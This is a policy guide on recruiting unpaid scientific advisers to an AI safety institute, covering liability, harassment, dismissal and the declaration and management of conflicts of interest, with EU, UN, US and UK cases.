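In 1959 the Air Force told GAO what problems volunteers could cause, even if the law allowed their use. It was unclear whether the government would be liable if a volunteer got hurt, lost property or injured someone else, and whether rules on security checks applied to volunteers. Most of these questions are still worth settling for an adviser on AI.

The most likely problems have changed, however. An adviser might tell an institute that a company's model is unsafe, and the company might sue if the remark leaks. Someone might also steal confidential results from the adviser's laptop. The published terms of the business department's college, Government Skills' college and the panel on children's lives online don't specify who would pay in either case. A university's insurance may not cover work for the government.

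In the agreement, the government should promise to pay an adviser's legal costs and any damages arising from work done honestly and within the remit. The promise can exclude deliberate leaks and reckless behaviour. Without it, an adviser might have to defend a lawsuit alone, and so would have a strong reason to soften bad news.

The same three sets of terms don't mention harassment either, although several of Britain's Covid-19 advisers received abuse and threats. People are also starting to feel strongly about AI. DSIT's college lets members decide whether the department publishes their names, while the business department publishes everyone's. Publishing names is better for accountability, because outsiders can't check the interests of an adviser they don't know about. The institute can publish each adviser's name and declaration of interests but leave out direct email addresses and photographs.

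An adviser who receives threats should have a named person to call at the institute, including at weekends. That person should be able to contact the police and the university's security staff, and help get the adviser's home address removed from websites. This support should continue after the role ends, since the abuse may not stop then.

### Ending the role

Advisers should be able to leave at any time without giving a reason, though a few weeks' notice is polite. The institute needs more detailed rules for dismissing an adviser, because a scientist it dismisses after an unwelcome report will suspect that the report was the reason.

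DSIT can stand down its panel on children's lives online, or a single member, for four reasons: the panel has done its job, the member can't take part enough, a conflict of interest can't be managed, or ministers have changed direction. A change of direction is a reasonable ground for closing a whole panel, but it is much too broad for removing one member, because a minister could use it against anyone who disagrees.

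The business department ends membership immediately for a breach or grave misconduct, but its chief scientific adviser makes that decision with a panel of independent advisers. An AI safety institute should copy that safeguard. It could suspend an adviser's access to secret material on the day a problem arises, then let someone outside the institute help decide whether to dismiss the adviser. The European Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks its rules on confidentiality or independence. Because it has a reserve list of replacements, it doesn't have to keep an expert after a serious breach.

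When an adviser leaves for any reason, the institute should close their accounts that day, collect any papers and equipment, and confirm in writing which duties continue.

### Checklist before the first day

The official should be able to tick every item before sending the adviser any papers. The first three apply only in the United States.

- [ ] The appointment letter names the law that allows the post to be unpaid.
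- [ ] The adviser has signed and dated a waiver with both statements about pay.
- [ ] The lawyers have estimated the days of service, and decided whether the group is a federal advisory committee.
- [ ] The adviser's employer has agreed to the role in writing.
- [ ] The agreement gives the subject, the maximum number of days, the end date and the limit on expenses.
- [ ] The security check matches the most sensitive material the adviser will see.
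- [ ] Every paper will carry a marking that shows whether the adviser can share it, and until when it stays secret.
- [ ] The adviser has listed current research projects and knows the deadline for the institute's check of drafts.
- [ ] The institute's agreements with AI companies allow the access it plans to give.
- [ ] The government has promised to cover legal costs, and the adviser has a phone number to call about threats.
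- [ ] Someone outside the institute will have a say in any dismissal.

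## Identifying advisers' ties to AI companies and funders

An unpaid adviser may receive a salary or laboratory funding from a company whose models the institute tests, or from a funder with strong views about AI. The institute usually learns of such ties from the adviser's declaration of interests, so the declaration form has to ask about them.

### How each tie could bend advice

The European Commission's form for the AI Act panel is a good example of a standard declaration. The table compares the form's eight headings with nine ties that an AI researcher may have.

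| Tie | How it could bend advice | What the EU form covers |
|---|---|---|
| Second job at an AI company | The adviser avoids proposing a test that the employer's model would fail | Paid and unpaid posts in the past five years |
| Shares | A bad finding could make them worth less | Current holdings above €10,000 or 5% of the votes |
| Consulting | The adviser wants the next contract | The past five years |
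| Company research grants | The adviser avoids subjects the company dislikes | The past five years, including grants to the adviser's research organisation |
| Free computing or model access | The company could withdraw it from a critic | Only the general phrase "non-monetary support" |
| Philanthropic funding | The adviser adopts the funder's priorities | Funders with "an interest in the field" |
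| Grants from the institute itself | The adviser goes easy on the institute's own work | The same phrase, which applicants may not connect with a government body |
| Hope of a future job | The adviser avoids offending a possible employer | No direct question |
| Public stance on AI risk | The adviser resists evidence against it | Formal testimony, and posts in which the adviser defended an opinion |

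The biggest gap in disclosure is probably the hope of a future job. AI companies can pay much more than universities, so a researcher who plans to apply to one next year has a reason to avoid criticizing it now. The company hasn't paid the researcher anything, and the researcher may not have told anyone about the plan. The Commission requires applicants to report "upcoming activities", but most people would take that to mean a job they have already accepted.

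The question about shares also has gaps. A professor who co-founded a start-up may own a stake that nobody has valued and may not know whether it exceeds €10,000. Such roles are common enough to matter. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. These included a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founding roles at firms such as Databricks.

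Free computing is easy to overlook because the adviser receives no money. But a laboratory that runs its experiments on a company's donated computers may have to stop work if the company ends the arrangement. Some researchers already declare this kind of help in detail. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) answers a checklist that covers free computing, model access, past jobs, shares and relatives at AI companies. The researchers had to list these ties whether or not they believed the ties had affected the research. The paper reports no company support and names the public grant that paid about $70 for the use of the models.

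Grants often go to an adviser's organisation rather than to the adviser. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported that Google had given Mila, the Montréal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, $10 million in three awards since 2016. A question limited to an adviser's own grants would not reveal this money, but the Commission's wording would cover it, at least for awards in the past five years.

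Grants from the institute bias advice in the government's favour, because an adviser with a pending application may hesitate to say that one of the institute's tests is badly designed. Officials may not see these grants as a source of bias, so the disclosure form should name the institute.

A public stance on AI risk is different from a tie to a company or funder, because almost every qualified adviser has one. Advisers who have spent years warning that AI will escape human control, or dismissing that danger, may find it hard to accept test results that contradict them. The institute needs to know these views to balance its panel, but they are not evidence of dishonesty.

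### How common industry ties are

In an early study of company funding among computer scientists, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 technology companies. They could establish the research funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had received awards or grants from at least one of the companies. When they also counted student funding and past jobs, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%).

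The first figure is very uncertain because of the 118 missing professors. The share would be 29% if none of them had company grants and 73% if all of them did. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that the four universities are among the richest in the field. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its list of companies leaves out Anthropic, and it gives a student fellowship from decades ago the same weight as a current contract.

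Newer studies have much larger samples but mostly count papers instead of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding. The share peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because authors don't always acknowledge their funders. The database also did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences.

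Working with company staff is more common than taking company money. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. Company staff wrote 2.68% of the papers on their own, so about a quarter of all papers were collaborations between company staff and people from universities or other organisations. The field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

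Officials need to know about individual scientists' ties, and the best recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for three kinds of ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X: funding, employment, and joint work with employees. Joint work was the most common, though it is a weaker tie than a salary.

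Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but 49% of the papers had at least one author with a tie recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules, because a small group of scientists had most of the ties. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. An institute that invites the best-known scientists will therefore probably have more company ties among its advisers than one that recruits widely.

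These figures bear on a disagreement about the EU panel. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), told the Commission that it would have no difficulty finding excellent experts without conflicts of interest. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, replied in effect that the best people often have grants or testing contracts from industry. If AI research resembles social media research, both are partly right, because most researchers have no industry ties but most of the famous ones do.

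Published disclosures are a poor way to find these ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. When the researchers compared journal editors' CVs with public records of company funding, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. An official who searches the internet for an adviser's funders will probably miss most of them, so the institute should ask for a full CV as well as a declaration.

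### What the EU panel's declarations can show

The European Commission publishes declarations for the panel's 60 members, so outsiders can compare them with what the members have published. But the declarations reflect only what the Commission asked and what each member thought relevant.

The panel's rules bar members from working for or contracting with an AI provider, so the declarations should contain no current jobs or consultancies of that kind. They are more useful for identifying past jobs, company grants to a member's university, larger shareholdings and relatives' interests. A "no" under shares means that no single holding is above the threshold, so a member could still own €9,000 of shares in each of five AI companies.

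Members' employers give some further clues. Most members work in universities, and the others in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit devoted to reducing risks from AI, announced that one of its research scientists had joined (CAIS, 2026), and the employer's name gives a fair idea of the scientist's concerns. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, so a sixth of the panel may already know each other professionally. The form has no question about ties between members, although they may find it harder to contradict a close colleague than a stranger.

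The AI Office can check declarations against public information, such as publications. If public records of AI funding are as sparse as those for social media research, this check will catch little undeclared funding. It would work better for jobs, which people tend to list online.

The Commission promises to publish each declaration only while the member serves, so outsiders who want to track changes should save copies. The Commission also tries to keep the declarations out of search results, which protects members' relatives but makes the declarations harder to find.

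ARIA, a British research funder, collects details of its leaders' shareholdings, expired interests and relatives' interests but does not publish them. Its July 2025 register lists a "nil return" for six of the 29 people it covers. Readers can't tell whether those six own shares in an AI company or left one the month before. The register names David Dalrymple's consultancy client, Survival and Flourishing, without giving the amount or describing the work. An institute could keep exact sums private and still publish the name of each company, the type of tie and a broad range for its value.

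### Ties that begin after the appointment

The list of contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shows how quickly a declaration of interests can go out of date. The project lasted just over a year and had 32 senior advisers. According to notes in the list, Pascale Fung contributed before taking up a role at Meta, and Olubayo Adekanmbi contributed before joining EqualyzAI.

Two out of 32 is about 6%. At that rate, a panel of eight would lose about one member to a company over two years. Two cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but an institute should expect to lose members this way.

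The notes are a good practice because readers can see that the company did not employ the adviser at the time, but they don't show when the job discussions began. An adviser might comment on a company's safety methods in March, accept its offer in May and start in September. Readers would want to know about the March advice, so advisers should tell the institute when serious talks start.

Advisers' past financial ties also matter. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, Hayes cites an analysis of 385 meetings of advisers to the FDA, the US drug regulator. Few advisers had active conflicts, but at 27% of the meetings at least one voting member had a past financial tie. The FDA publishes current conflicts but does not routinely release past ones.

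### Whether ties change advice

There seems to be no good study of whether company ties change the advice of AI experts. Medicine has much better evidence, because FDA committees vote on individual drugs and their members report their financial interests.

In the main study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) matched the votes of 1,379 committee members with their reported interests. The data covered 15 years, about 380 meetings and almost 16,000 votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published the study. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

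Payment may not have caused this association. A company might hire experts who already like its drug and would have voted for it anyway. The cause matters less to an official than to a scientist, because either way the tie is a sign that the adviser may lean towards the company.

A later study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a less consistent pattern using two measures of financial ties to drug companies. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval on the FDA's own narrow measure, but significantly less likely to on a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also found that members linked to advocacy groups tended to vote in particular ways, some for approval and some against. A disclosure form that covers only money may therefore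 miss ties that matter just as much.

Results are similar in studies of clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines by authors with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). If 50 out of 100 guidelines without conflicts favoured a treatment, the estimate implies that 63 out of 100 with conflicts would. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 85, a range that includes both no bias and a large one.

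Industry funding may affect research more than it affects advisers. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of nutrition science in which research paid for entirely by industry was about seven times more likely to reach a favourable conclusion than research with no industry money. If AI research has anything like this problem, an adviser with no ties could still pass on biased conclusions by relying on other people's papers.

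The drug studies are most relevant when an institute seeks advice on one company's product, such as whether an unreleased model has adequate safeguards. An adviser whose only tie is to that company is in much the same position as the FDA members who tended to favour the drug's maker.

An adviser's ties to competing drug companies may cancel out when a committee votes on one firm's drug, because a competitor could gain from a rejection. But when a government is deciding on a general policy, such as whether every AI company should have to submit its models for testing, the companies may all want the same answer. An adviser with contracts from three of them could have a stronger reason to oppose testing than an adviser with one.

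Influence on AI advice is also harder to detect, because an AI adviser may leave a difficult question out of their comments, whereas an FDA member casts a recorded vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research, where company ties were especially common in work on how users share misinformation and scarce in work on how the platforms behave. They could not show that company money caused the difference. An institute can guard against such omissions by asking an adviser without ties to list the important questions before anyone else comments. If the EU panel published how each member voted on its formal alerts, researchers could eventually repeat the drug studies for AI.

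### The dispute over philanthropic funders

Much research on the dangers of advanced AI has relied on donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its supporters think AI could cause a global catastrophe. The movement's best-known funder in this field was Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025.

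The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, argued in Byline Times in 2023 that people linked to the movement had gained too much influence over Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. The group said their focus on future catastrophes would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. It added that large technology companies would benefit, because they would face fewer questions about their present conduct and could support rules that kept out smaller competitors.

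The critics also pointed to close ties among donors, researchers and companies. According to the article, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, while one of the funder's technical advisers was working there. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not respond when The Citizens asked how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice.

One defence of this funding is that a charity has no AI product to sell. Its grants also paid for safety research when governments had few specialists of their own. Most recipients probably worried about AI before they applied, so the money may have supported their opinions without changing them. Many of them want stricter testing, which would cost the companies money. An institute whose job is to study severe risks can hardly exclude the people who have studied them longest. Their concern is also no longer unusual, as the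 AI Security Institute's letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026 showed.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a shared belief can be a conflict of interest. A shared belief alone probably shouldn't count as one, because then nobody with an opinion could advise. Financial dependence is more of a concern, because a scientist who gets 70% of a laboratory's budget from one foundation has good reason to avoid annoying that foundation, even if it has no product to sell. The critics' claim that the funding serves large technology companies is weaker, since the same grants often support work that those companies would rather not see.

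Shared funding across the panel may be a more serious problem than any one member's ties. Six of the eight members could have grants from the same foundation and each give an honest opinion. But if the foundation chose them because they share its priorities, the institute will get the same view from all six. The secretariat should count how many members each funder supports and recruit elsewhere if one supports too many. It should apply the same limit to foundations and think tanks that oppose regulation.

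A non-profit employer can also pass on a company's influence. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines people who speak for the public on FDA committees, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has paid less attention to these indirect ties than to its scientists' ties. An adviser on AI who works for a charity should therefore name the charity's main donors, including any who own a large stake in an AI company.

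### Questions for a declaration form

The form should give more space to employment, consulting and advisory roles than to shares. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* identified 135 guideline authors with conflicts, of whom 61% had been consultants, advisory board members or employees and only 7% owned shares. Shares may be more common in AI, where start-ups often pay partly in equity, but a form that focused on them would still miss many other ties.

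It also helps if advisers explain how a tie relates to their advice, because readers learn much more from this than from a company's name alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is a good model. It discloses that several of its recommendations, including standards for testing AI security, matched services sold by the company Irregular and could expand Irregular's market.

The questions below cover the past five years unless otherwise stated. "AI company" means any business that builds, sells or tests AI systems, or invests heavily in them. Advisers should list every tie, whether or not they think it affects their judgement, and give sums in broad ranges. They should update their answers every year, and within a week of any change.

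1. Which AI companies have employed you, including part-time, visiting and unpaid posts? Do you have a right to return to any of them?
2. Which AI companies have you advised, tested models for, spoken for or represented in a legal case? What did they pay?
3. What shares, options or other stakes do you own in AI companies, of any value? Include start-ups that nobody has valued.
4. Which companies have given grants, gifts or fellowships to you, your students or your research group? What share of the group's current budget comes from each?
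5. Which companies have given you free or cheap computing, data, or special access to models? Can they withdraw it, or review your papers before you publish?
6. Which foundations or individual donors have funded your work on AI? What share of your group's current budget comes from each, and do you know of any stakes they hold in AI companies?
7. Who are the main donors to your employer or research centre for its work on AI?
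8. Have you received money from this institute, or do you have an application pending or planned?
9. In the past 12 months, have you discussed a job, contract or investment with an AI company? Do you expect to in the next 12?
10. Do you own patents, software or other products that could gain or lose value because of the institute's work?
11. Do your partner, parents, children or anyone else in your household work for an AI company or own a stake in one?
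12. What public positions have you taken on the risks or regulation of AI? Include testimony, open letters and membership of campaign groups.
13. Which of the institute's staff or other advisers are your relatives, close friends, current colleagues, or former students or supervisors?
14. If the institute followed your advice on the subject in your remit, which of the people and organisations you have listed could gain or lose?

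## Deciding what to do about a conflict of interest

Some declared ties require no action. A scientist who spent one summer at an AI company nine years ago, for example, can usually advise on anything. For more serious ties, an institute has five main responses, ranging from mild to severe.

| Response | What happens | When it is usually enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the tie | Anyone who reads the advice can see it | A past job, or a small grant that has ended | Readers don't know how far to discount the advice |
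| Recuse | The adviser gets no papers on the item and leaves the meeting | The tie matters for an occasional item | It fails if the tie affects most of the agenda or most of the panel |
| Narrow the remit | The appointment letter rules out a company or subject for the whole term | The institute can predict where the problem will arise | The institute loses the adviser's help on that subject |
| Sell the holding | The adviser sells the shares, or gives up an outside post | The tie affects most of the role | Private shares may have no buyer, and old loyalties remain |
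| Refuse the appointment | The institute chooses someone else | Nothing milder would leave enough useful work | The institute may lose rare knowledge |

The order is only a rough guide. Selling £500 of shares in a listed company, for example, takes a few minutes and is much less trouble than leaving the room every month for two years. Publication should normally accompany the other responses, because outsiders can't judge whether a recusal was wide enough unless they know what the tie was.

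A recused adviser should leave before the discussion starts, because someone who joins the discussion and only abstains from the vote has already had most of their influence. The secretariat shouldn't send the adviser the papers for that item, and colleagues shouldn't ask for the adviser's opinion informally afterwards. The minutes should record when the adviser left and came back.

Advisers shouldn't decide alone what to do about their own ties. The official who recruited them is also a poor judge, because that official wants the appointment to go ahead. A small institute could give the decision to an ethics official in its parent department.

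### European, United Nations and American rules

The European Union rules out the most obvious ties before it appoints anyone. Under Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation, members of the AI Act panel can't work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models during their two-year term. They also can't have a contract with a provider if the contract could affect their independence. The rule covers small AI companies as well as Google and OpenAI.

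Article 10 requires members to declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or that people could reasonably think compromises it, including relevant circumstances of close family. It does not mention shares or past jobs. Members must update the declaration whenever something changes, and the Commission considers possible conflicts again each time it assigns a task.

Research funding is harder to classify under these rules. A company usually signs a grant agreement with a university, so the professor may have no contract with the company even if the grant pays for the whole laboratory. A colleague who signs a €500 contract with the company to give a talk has a much weaker tie to it, but that tie fits the wording of the ban better. Someone then has to decide whether €500 could affect the colleague's independence.

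The UN panel admits people whom the EU would exclude. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 people, including staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Several others run or co-founded smaller technology firms. When António Guterres proposed the members, he told reporters that they would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. He meant that they serve in a personal capacity, so they shouldn't take instructions from an employer. But Meta's research director still works for the company and would have good reason to be careful about criticising it.

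The General Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, but its stated objection was that the UN was exceeding its mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The looser rule is easier to defend for the UN panel than it would be for the EU one, because the UN panel summarises research and has no power over any company. An alert from the EU panel, by contrast, can lead the AI Office to take measures against a particular provider.

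In the United States, federal employees commit a crime under section 208 of Title 18 of the United States Code if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The rule applies to special government employees, including unpaid outside scientists.

The law also treats other people's financial interests as the adviser's own. These are the interests of:

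- a spouse, a child under 18 or a general business partner;
- any organisation in which the adviser is an employee, officer, director, trustee or general partner; and
- anyone with whom the adviser is negotiating a job or has already arranged one.

A professor is a university employee, so advising on a contract for that university could be a crime even if the professor would get none of the money. The American rule on future jobs is also stricter than the EU's declaration form, which has no direct question about them. Once an adviser starts job talks with an AI company, they can't advise on that company's contract without an exemption or a waiver.

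Three of the exceptions matter for scientific advisers:

1. **Minor interests.** The Office of Government Ethics can exempt whole classes of interest by regulation if they are too remote or too small to affect an employee's work.
2. **The individual waiver.** The adviser discloses the interest in full. The official responsible for the appointment then decides, in writing and in advance, that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the adviser's work.
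3. **The advisory committee waiver.** This is only for special government employees on federal advisory committees, including people the government is considering for one. The official reviews the person's financial disclosure report and certifies in writing that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

The two waivers depend on different tests. An adviser with $2 million of shares in an AI company would probably fail the individual test, because the interest is so large. The same person could still get an advisory committee waiver if few other people had the expertise. Anyone can ask the agency for a copy of either waiver, although the agency can withhold some details.

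The official who grants the waiver is also responsible for the appointment, and so may be too willing to approve it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury (2025) proposed tighter rules in the *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, which would make the chairs and vice-chairs of advisory committees pass the stricter individual test. The document is campaigning material, but the proposal makes sense because a chair influences every item on the agenda and can't easily recuse themselves from a few.

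Section 208 also covers only a "particular matter", such as a contract or an investigation. Warren and Stansbury objected that Elon Musk, as a special government employee, did not have to recuse himself from work that affected his own companies if it fell outside this fairly narrow definition. In AI, advice on one company's model would normally be covered, but advice on a broad national strategy might not be, even if the strategy was worth far more to the company.

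### Selling or freezing an investor's holdings

Ian Hogarth owned stakes in several AI companies when he became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. A chair has more power than an outside adviser, so the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had good reason to be strict. The terms it agreed with him are in the department's document *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

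Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to the Taskforce's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, a fourth company within the Taskforce's scope. He also sold his shares in Faculty, which the department had not considered a conflict.

The department also fixed the sale price at the value on the date he became chair. Suppose a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 when he sold it. He would receive £100,000, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened after he took the job, including the Taskforce's own decisions. The buyer would gain £200,000, so a department that copies this rule should also check who the buyer is.

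Hogarth stayed a general partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to keep out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope and not to pass on non-public information. The department can check whether he has sold his shares, but checking what he says to colleagues at Plural would be much harder, so this part of the agreement depends largely on trust.

Matt Clifford's terms as AI Opportunities Adviser mostly froze his investments rather than requiring him to sell them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a list of about 40 direct investments and several private funds. During the appointment he could make no new investments in AI or related fields, and he needed written permission to change the size of his existing holdings in those fields. He had to withdraw from public procurement decisions and from any matter in which he had a financial interest.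 The only holding he had to try to sell was his stake in Faculty, within six months if possible and for no more than it was worth when he signed.

A freeze is practical for someone with dozens of stakes in private companies, many of which probably had no ready buyer. But Clifford would still gain if government policy made AI start-ups more valuable, and his job was to advise on the opportunities from AI. Recusal would not have solved that problem, because he would have had to withdraw from much of the job. A safety adviser with the same investments could lose money by recommending stricter tests.

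Clifford's terms continued for 10 weeks after the role ended. During that time he could not advise Entrepreneur First (the investment company he co-founded) or the companies it had invested in that the terms covered. The department's most senior official could release him early if Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information. The published conditions set no waiting period before he could take a job at an AI company.

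That became relevant in 2026, when Clifford took his role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA. In a letter that UK Parliament published, the committee's chair asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this, and what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained. The letter made no finding of wrongdoing. The published records for Hogarth and Clifford show what each man owned and agreed to do, but contain no evidence that an investment changed any advice.

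An unpaid scientist who advises for five days a year should rarely have to sell investments. Recusal or a narrower remit will usually be enough, and requiring a sale would put off many good candidates. That requirement makes more sense for a chair or someone who advises every week.

### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles

The concern about Yoshua Bengio is that, while he held official roles, public money went to organisations he founded. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would pay Mila, the Montréal research institute, £720,000 without a competition. Mila would employ the writers and other staff for the next International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired.

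The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025) justified the direct award partly by citing Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, who as chair decided the report's final scope and selected its writers and senior advisers. It argued that these people had to answer to him, and that no other organisation could provide such a direct link. The department confirmed the award in May, with the work to run until March 2026.

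The argument is practical, but it means the minister's choice of chair also largely decided who got the contract. A department could avoid this by deciding who will employ the staff before it appoints the chair. If that is impossible, someone other than the chair should approve the budget and check the work.

The department recorded in the notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but it has not published the assessment. When asked in the House of Lords whether the department would publish it or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed. This account comes from Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), a commentary on Bengio's roles.

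The other payment came from the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's research programme. Bengio sits on its expert advisory board and leads a project it funds at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. In October 2026 another question in the Lords covered the board's part in funding decisions, its members' declarations and recusals, and LawZero's award. According to Kahl, the government answered that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the board had no role in choosing individual grants. The government didn't address declarations and recusals.

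The AI Security Institute's description of the selection fits the government's answer. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects got funding. The institute openly described LawZero as Bengio's organisation.

But an advisory board can affect who gets money without choosing any grants. If it steers a programme towards the subjects its members study, their laboratories will have a better chance of funding. At the launch, the UK government described the project as "guided by" the board. Kahl points out that the government published the first call for applications on the day it announced the board. The board could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted its members beforehand, and nobody has said publicly whether they did.

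The evidence shows that Bengio held these roles and that two organisations he founded received public money or awards. It does not show that he influenced either award, received any of the money himself or failed to declare an interest. Kahl alleges none of this and presents the gaps as questions for the government.

Like Bengio, advisory board member Zico Kolter has a relevant tie. He is on the board of OpenAI, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. OpenAI backs the project, along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to the AI Security Institute. So the institute needs a general rule for the advisory board.

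The institute could answer most of these questions with a one-page note after each funding round, listing who helped write the call, which board members had links to applicants, and what those members did about those links. It could also make board members choose, before each call, between advising on its contents and letting their organisations apply.

### The UN panel's undisclosed interests

The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 without declarations of its members' interests. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised this omission. The panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not given the amounts or any conditions. The paper said that none of this was evidence that outside interests had captured the panel.

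They also argued that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risks from the newest AI systems matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity. The UN may have chosen these scientists because their subject was important, which would explain the match. But the panel hadn't explained how it ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether the members' interests had influenced the emphasis.

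The criticism became sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts", but this does not prove that anyone changed a finding to please a donor.

According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nomination and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. Kahl considers this procedure a good example of how to manage conflicts. The disagreement is mainly about whether a private check is enough. Outsiders can't tell whether a member who works for Meta recused themselves from a passage about Meta's models, or whether the UN thought that necessary.

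Other international bodies have settled this in different ways. Tucker and colleagues describe three:

- The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

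The critics recommend full publication for the UN panel, along with a conflict-of-interest committee and recusal rules. That seems right for a panel that includes company employees. Under the confidential model, the public has to trust the committee, which works better when the committee has had years to earn that trust. The critics also followed their own advice by disclosing that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had belonged to the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

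Part of the problem comes from the resolution that created the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations explained that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. For the climate panel and a similar one on biodiversity, an assembly of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. An official who sets up a panel should write these rules before appointing anyone, because sitting members will have a personal stake in how strict the rules are.

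### Technology executives on the US president's science council

In 2026 President Donald Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. They included Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, Larry Ellison of Oracle, and Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, co-founders of Google and Meta. The only academic was John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to R&D World. Under President Joe Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the main American bodies of elected scientists, engineers and doctors.

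Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies on which the council would advise. Several members do lead companies that the federal government regulates, and Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. But Jones spoke before the council had issued any recommendations, so her criticism was a reasonable warning about what members might do rather than evidence that any of them had used the role for private gain.

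Recusal works badly on a council like this. If the members discussed export rules for AI chips, the six executives named above would all have reason to leave, because their companies make the chips, buy them or sell machines that contain them. The council would lose almost half its members and most of its knowledge of the subject. If they all stayed, the president would get advice from the people with the most to gain.

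A government can still hear from executives by inviting them as representatives of their companies. It can then ask a separate group without those ties to judge what they say.

### DOGE staff and the missing disclosure records

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a project Trump started in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff. Most of its people were not scientific advisers, but at least 27 were special government employees. Auditors tried to find out who had filed the financial disclosures that ethics officials use to spot conflicts, and published the results in August 2026 in GAO's *DOGE* (2026).

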